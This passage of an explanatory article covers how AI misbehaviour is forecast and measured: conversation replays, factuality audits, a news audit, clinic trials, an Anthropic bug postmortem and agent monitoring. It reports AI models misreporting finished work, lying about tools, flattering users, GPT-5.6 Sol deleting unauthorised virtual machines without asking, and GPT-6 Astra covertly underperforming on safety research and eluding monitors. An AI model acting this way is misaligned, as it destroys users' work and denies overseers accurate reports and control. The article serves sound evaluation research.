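To check how realistic the simulations were, they showed a judge a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated run as real 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Both the imitator and the judge were based on GPT-5.4, so a better judge might have noticed more differences. OpenAI later used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge newer simulations, and it picked the simulated run about 42% of the time.

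The researchers tested the simulation more directly by checking whether it reproduced known rates of misbehaviour. When they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the original runs. This is encouraging, but forecasting a new model is harder because it may take a different path from the old one, which makes the original conversation less useful to the imitator.

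### Conversations that anyone can use

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they may be able to use WildChat instead, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of the conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They also identified the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy is too low to settle a close comparison, but outsiders have few alternatives. They usually don't know the previous model's rates either, so they can't use the simplest baseline.

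In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between the estimated rates and the rates in real use. About 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely related to agents, such as lying about tools or misreporting finished work. These larger errors are unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

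Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning, even though reading it helps a grader spot dishonesty. In Williams and colleagues' test, hiding the reasoning raised the average error on the dishonesty categories from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned. The ranking almost matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across the 11 models that appeared in both. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because ordinary chats reveal something about behaviour in dangerous situations or because both rankings mostly reflect common faults such as overconfidence. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour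 OpenAI's models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share that bias.

### What the forecasts leave out

None of the 20 categories measures whether answers are correct. "Fabricated facts" comes closest, but it counts only statements that the model presents as true after indicating in its reasoning that they are not. A wrong date for a battle doesn't count if the model's reasoning gives no sign that the date is wrong. OpenAI suggests that the method could forecast any property of a model's behaviour. Factual accuracy would be an obvious candidate, but the grader would need the right answer to whatever users asked.

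A model grades both the forecasts and the outcomes, so they can agree and still be wrong. GPT-5.4's measured rate of self-harm violations was 3.7 per 100,000 replies. If the grader wrongly flagged just 3 harmless replies in every 100,000, most of those cases would be false alarms, but the forecast would look just as accurate because it would include the same false alarms. OpenAI had checked its graders for earlier work, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect.

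All the researchers worked for OpenAI, which also built the models, chose the categories and holds the data. Registering the forecasts and publishing the failures makes the study more credible, but nobody outside the company can repeat it on the same conversations. The sample left out business customers, programmers who use the models through OpenAI's API, users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and conversations with attached files. The rates may differ in those cases.

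A replay will usually miss very rare events. OpenAI puts the practical limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Testing risky inputs more heavily and correcting for it, as Kim and colleagues did with arithmetic problems, might reveal rarer failures, but only those that the old conversations can trigger.

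### Use in later releases

OpenAI has continued to publish such forecasts. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content in ChatGPT than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent finished work about 30% less often. These forecasts compare two simulations, which removes some of the error from the environment. They are still tentative because OpenAI tested each change at a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories. Among 20 categories with no real change, up to two would, on average, appear to have changed.

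To check the environment, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and compared the simulated rates with the actual ones. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking, but this is only mildly reassuring because an earlier version had underestimated that behaviour 21-fold.

The card also reports that OpenAI could not fairly score its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. A developer can check a forecast only if it keeps the old measuring procedure, even after building a better one.

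The coding forecasts have been partly confirmed once. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take severe actions that users would object to, such as deleting data without permission. OpenAI reports increases of similar size when its staff used the model, though the card doesn't give the two figures side by side.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged 34 severe actions by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The result was similar without the runs in which either model showed evaluation awareness. But the monitor relies on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did, so some of the drop could come from missed cases. The contents list of OpenAI's card for Astra includes a section on forecasts for internal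 coding but none for ChatGPT conversations.

No independent group appears to have replicated the forecasting study. The closest outside work is *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), in which the bank Nubank describes simulating conversations with its customer-service agents before release. Nubank reports that a batch of 100 conversations took under ten minutes and that the simulation caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. It replaces any tool that could change a customer's data with an imitation, so the simulation misses delays and faults in the real banking systems. The bank uses the simulation to reject bad versions of an agent and live trials to decide which to deploy.

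## Monitoring, audits and incidents after release

Once a model is in use, people can count its failures instead of forecasting them. To get a failure rate, they divide the count by a total, such as the number of claims, answers or patients, and the choice of total can change which model looks better. They also miss some failures, because users don't notice every false statement and companies don't check most of their models' work.

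### Factual errors in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) estimates how often ChatGPT gets facts wrong. OpenAI had four models with web browsing enabled answer prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. Another language model, also with web access, then checked the answers for errors. The results are in a chart published with the card, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

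| | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 (earlier reasoning model) | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o (earlier fast model) | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Only the first column includes minor errors. The reasoning version of GPT-5 made about one wrong claim for every three answers, but fewer than one answer in 20 contained a major error.

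When people checked the same claims, they agreed with the grading model 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and found that the model tended to catch more real errors than the people. Still, disagreement on a quarter of the claims is large compared with an error rate of 4.5%, so the exact rates are doubtful. The comparison between GPT-5 and o3 is more trustworthy, because the same model graded both and o3's error rate was nearly three times as high.

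OpenAI used this method again in December 2025. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2's reasoning version was about as accurate as its predecessors or slightly more accurate. With browsing, fewer than 1% of its claims were wrong in each of five fields, including law, finance and news. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reported that answers with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1, but OpenAI had set reasoning effort to the maximum, which many users don't do.

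In the newest system cards, OpenAI reports testing GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5, and Astra made substantially fewer than Sol. OpenAI warns that error rates should be much higher on these conversations than in ordinary use, for which the cards give no estimate. The cards are therefore evidence that factual accuracy improved during 2026, but not of how often ChatGPT is wrong.

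A test built from old models' mistakes can also favour new models. Suppose an old model and a new one each always fail on 5% of prompts, and the two sets of prompts are unrelated. If testers collect the prompts where users caught the old model failing, the old model will fail on all of them and the new one on about 5%, even though they are equally accurate overall. OpenAI's flagged conversations come from several earlier models, and users don't flag every error, so the bias in that data is probably much smaller.

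Measured improvement also depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per answer. On flagged prompts, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its answers were 18% less likely to contain an error. The gap was wider for the next model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its answers were only 3% less likely to contain an error, because it made more claims in each answer.

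If a model makes ten claims per answer and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about 40% of its answers contain at least one error. If a new model lowers that chance by 23%, to 3.85%, but makes 13 claims per answer, the share is still about 40%. The longer answers may be more useful, but someone who relies on every claim in an answer is just as likely to rely on an error.

Readers can also misunderstand what a "hallucination rate" measures. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal hallucination benchmark. It lists this benchmark under alignment and reports that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities. The benchmark therefore probably measures false claims a model makes about its own capabilities, rather than errors about the world.

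Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed the figure from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the scaffold and the test run. Two Stanford researchers pointed out that the system card doesn't give the number of test questions. A rate of 4.2% would have a standard error of 1.4 percentage points with 200 questions and 0.3 points with 5,000, so outsiders can't tell whether the change was larger than chance alone would explain.

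### Rare situations in ordinary traffic

OpenAI has sometimes published both a test result and a measurement from live use for the same behaviour, such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In OpenAI's test on a fixed set of messages like those real users send, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, which is 64% lower. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The test predicted the size of the improvement well, though this is only one behaviour in one release.

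A model can improve on average while getting much worse in rare situations. In trials with real users just before GPT-5.2's release, monitors that read the models' reasoning flagged GPT-5.2 as deceptive 1.6% of the time, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1. Deception included inventing facts and lying about tools. But OpenAI also tested the models on questions about images after removing the images. When the instructions required a strict format, such as a single whole number, GPT-5.2 made up an answer 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1.

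If one request in 10,000 were of this kind, the deterioration would add only about 0.005 percentage points to the overall rate of deception. The increase would be much larger for a company that uses the model to read numbers from scanned forms, some of which fail to upload.

### Answers about the news

Independent audits don't depend on a developer's data or grader. The BBC led the largest audit of AI answers about news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

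The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious ones in 31% of answers. The press release also reports major accuracy problems in 20%, including invented details and outdated information (EBU, 2025). A companion EBU guide sorts the errors into more detailed categories, including invented links, syndicated articles credited to the wrong publisher, an overconfident tone and refusals to answer legitimate questions.

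Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37% and averaged about 34%. An overall figure for "AI assistants" is therefore a poor guide to any particular assistant.

The 45% can also include answers in which every fact was right, because an answer with no sources could count as having a significant problem. The broadcasters chose the questions and asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible, which gave the assistants more chances to credit it wrongly. People who ask about other subjects, or don't care which publisher an answer comes from, may see a different rate of problems.

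The 20% rate for major accuracy problems seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2's claims about news were wrong. Part of the difference is that the first figure is a share of answers and the second is a share of claims. If 1% of claims are wrong and each answer contains eight claims, about 8% of answers contain an error. The EBU also tested models from earlier in 2025, and the journalists who graded them may have been stricter than OpenAI's grading model, especially about statements that were true a month earlier. No one has given the same answers to both kinds of grader, so it isn't clear how much each factor contributes.

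Assistants had improved since the BBC's first study, published in February 2025. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. The EBU compares only the BBC's results over time, because the other broadcasters hadn't taken part before. The improvement in these products may come from better models, better search tools or both.

### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

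Errors in an answer matter less if the person using it catches them, so some researchers measure the work that people do with a model's help. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic medical records. The tool used GPT-4o to check clinicians' work during a visit, and according to iAfrica it showed green for no problem, yellow for a warning and red for a critical safety concern.

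*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), by researchers at Penda, Nairobi County and OpenAI, compared clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool across 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians looked for errors in the clinicians' work. Clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

These figures measure the clinician and the tool together, because an alert, right or wrong, affects the patient only if the clinician acts on it. OpenAI attributes the result to a capable model, a design that fitted the clinicians' work, and active efforts to get them to use it. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* likewise emphasises that the tool ran in the background and raised an alert only when needed. A clinic that installed the same model as a separate chatbot, without training its staff, could get a much smaller benefit.

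A later trial tested whether patients did better when clinicians used a newer version of the tool, AI Consult 2.0. According to ReachMD, a medical education site, 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics were randomly assigned to work with or without it. Treatment failed in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it. Documentation and treatment planning improved, but the trial found no measurable short-term benefit in its main clinical outcome.

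The two studies are compatible. Many clinical errors may do no harm in the short term, and if the physicians in the first study relied heavily on written records, better record-keeping would itself have made the care look better. A small benefit would also be hard to detect when failure is so rare. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.8%, a trial would need about 73,000 visits per group, compared with about 2,300 for a fall to 1.0%. Both figures would need to be higher because visits to the same clinician tend to have similar results.

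### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which the company published that September, traced the problem to three overlapping bugs in the software and servers that ran the models; the models themselves hadn't changed.

The first bug, which began on 5 August, sent some ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a version Anthropic was preparing that could read up to a million tokens. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.

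The second bug appeared on 25 August. A faulty setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some answers to questions in English contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The third bug affected how the software chose the next token. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens before drawing one of them. A change to this code exposed a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. As a result, the software sometimes discarded the most probable token, so a model could produce the wrong word even when it had assigned the right probabilities.

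The first bug also shows that a problem with a small share of requests can affect a large share of users. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, even though under 1% of requests were misrouted for most of August. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a person who sent 50 would have a 33% chance of being affected at least once. The requests weren't independent, because after one went to the wrong server, later ones in the conversation tended to go there too. As a result, some users had a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

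Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the deterioration that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A wrong token in the middle of an answer may not change whether the final result passes a test. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the problems occurred. The three bugs produced different symptoms on different kinds of hardware, so the complaints looked inconsistent and had no clear single cause.

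Users' reports helped engineers isolate the bugs by providing evidence that the evaluations lacked, including specific examples of strange output and patterns across different uses. Anthropic then promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users. Testing the model on a separate, correctly configured server can't detect a fault in the servers that customers use. Even a test on those servers needs many questions to detect a fault that affects 0.8% of requests, particularly if the model can recover from it.

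### How companies limit their agents

Failure rates for agents also depend on how much freedom companies and users give them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025), based on a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 case studies, found that 68% of agents in production took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and that 74% of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate their agents.

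Short runs and frequent checks can make an unreliable agent look dependable. Suppose an agent has a constant 2% chance of making a serious mistake at each step. It will complete ten steps without a serious mistake 82% of the time, but 100 steps only 13% of the time. A company that uses it only for ten-step jobs, and has someone correct each result, may report very few failures. That record would be a poor guide to how often the agent would fail on longer jobs or without the checks.

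Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it act without their approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. A high or low interruption rate may therefore reflect how people supervise the agent rather than how often it makes mistakes.

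Claude Code also limits itself by stopping to ask for clarification, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Each of these questions may prevent a wrong result, but testers who count every request for help as a failure will find the agent less reliable than testers who count only wrong results.

Anthropic also examined how its customers used agents through its programming interface. About 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. A language model made these estimates, and it didn't always have information about what happened outside the conversation.

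The low share of irreversible actions matters for any forecast. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its actions, and 0.8% of all actions are irreversible, it will make about 8 irreversible mistakes per 100,000 actions. If customers started using the same agent for payments, and half of its actions became irreversible, that figure would rise to 500. The agent's mistakes would be far more harmful even though it made them at the same rate.

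OpenAI has measured the effect of one such design choice directly. It gave its models computer tasks in simulated workplaces, with ambiguous instructions and other traps, and ran them with and without a policy that tells the model when to ask the user for approval. These are the results from OpenAI:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any harmful or unauthorised outcome, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
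| With the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| With the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

A policy of asking for approval cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by four-fifths without any change to the model. It also hid much of the difference between Sol and Astra. Sol was more than five times as likely as Astra to make an unauthorised transaction when the policy was off, but less than twice as likely when it was on. A company that saw only the results with the policy on would underestimate the risk of turning it off for Sol. OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke mistakes, so the rates don't apply to ordinary work.

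### What automatic monitors miss

Agents produce more work than people can read, so developers use language models as monitors to search it for misbehaviour. The number of cases found depends on the monitor as well as the agent. OpenAI tested its monitor on 21 transcripts of severe misbehaviour from its staff's use of coding agents. It ran the monitor ten times on each transcript, and the monitor correctly rated the behaviour as severe in 97.6% of runs. On 63 borderline cases the figure was 69%.

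These tests used kinds of misbehaviour OpenAI already knew about. To imitate an unfamiliar kind, OpenAI removed the description of each category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the severe cases as at least moderately serious, but it rated fewer than half as severe. Staff mainly reviewed cases with a severe rating, so they would have overlooked most of the severe cases that the monitor rated lower. OpenAI has since been developing further checks on cases with lower ratings.

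A monitor designed to detect forbidden actions may miss poor work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its monitors had mostly failed to detect when GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

### What an incident report can establish

OpenAI's monitor caught an incident involving GPT-5.6 Sol. A user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers on a shared server), specified by name. OpenAI reports that when Sol couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. Sol later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines might have been lost. It stopped after the user objected.

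The report shows how an agent with these permissions can delete the wrong machines. It also suggests that the software could refuse to delete any machine that isn't on the user's list, a safeguard that would be worth having even if the failure were very rare. But the monitor wrote the published summary, so some details could be wrong, and the summary doesn't establish whether any work was lost.

The report can't show how often Sol makes this mistake. For that, one would need the number of times it had deleted machines, including all the times it deleted the right ones. The expected number of incident reports is

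reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures noticed and reported

so the number of reports can rise because an agent is more popular or because people watch it more closely. Consider two hypothetical coding agents:

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion tasks | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Failure rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Failures | 10 | 10 |
| Share noticed and reported | 50% | 20% |
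| Reports | 5 | 2 |

An agent can have more incident reports than one that is 100 times as likely to fail, if it is used much more or its failures are reported more often. The same problem affects public incidents, such as the Replit agent's deletion of a company's database in 2025. To estimate the risk for the next customer, we would need to know how many sessions gave the agent access to a live database and how many of those ended badly without anyone reporting it.
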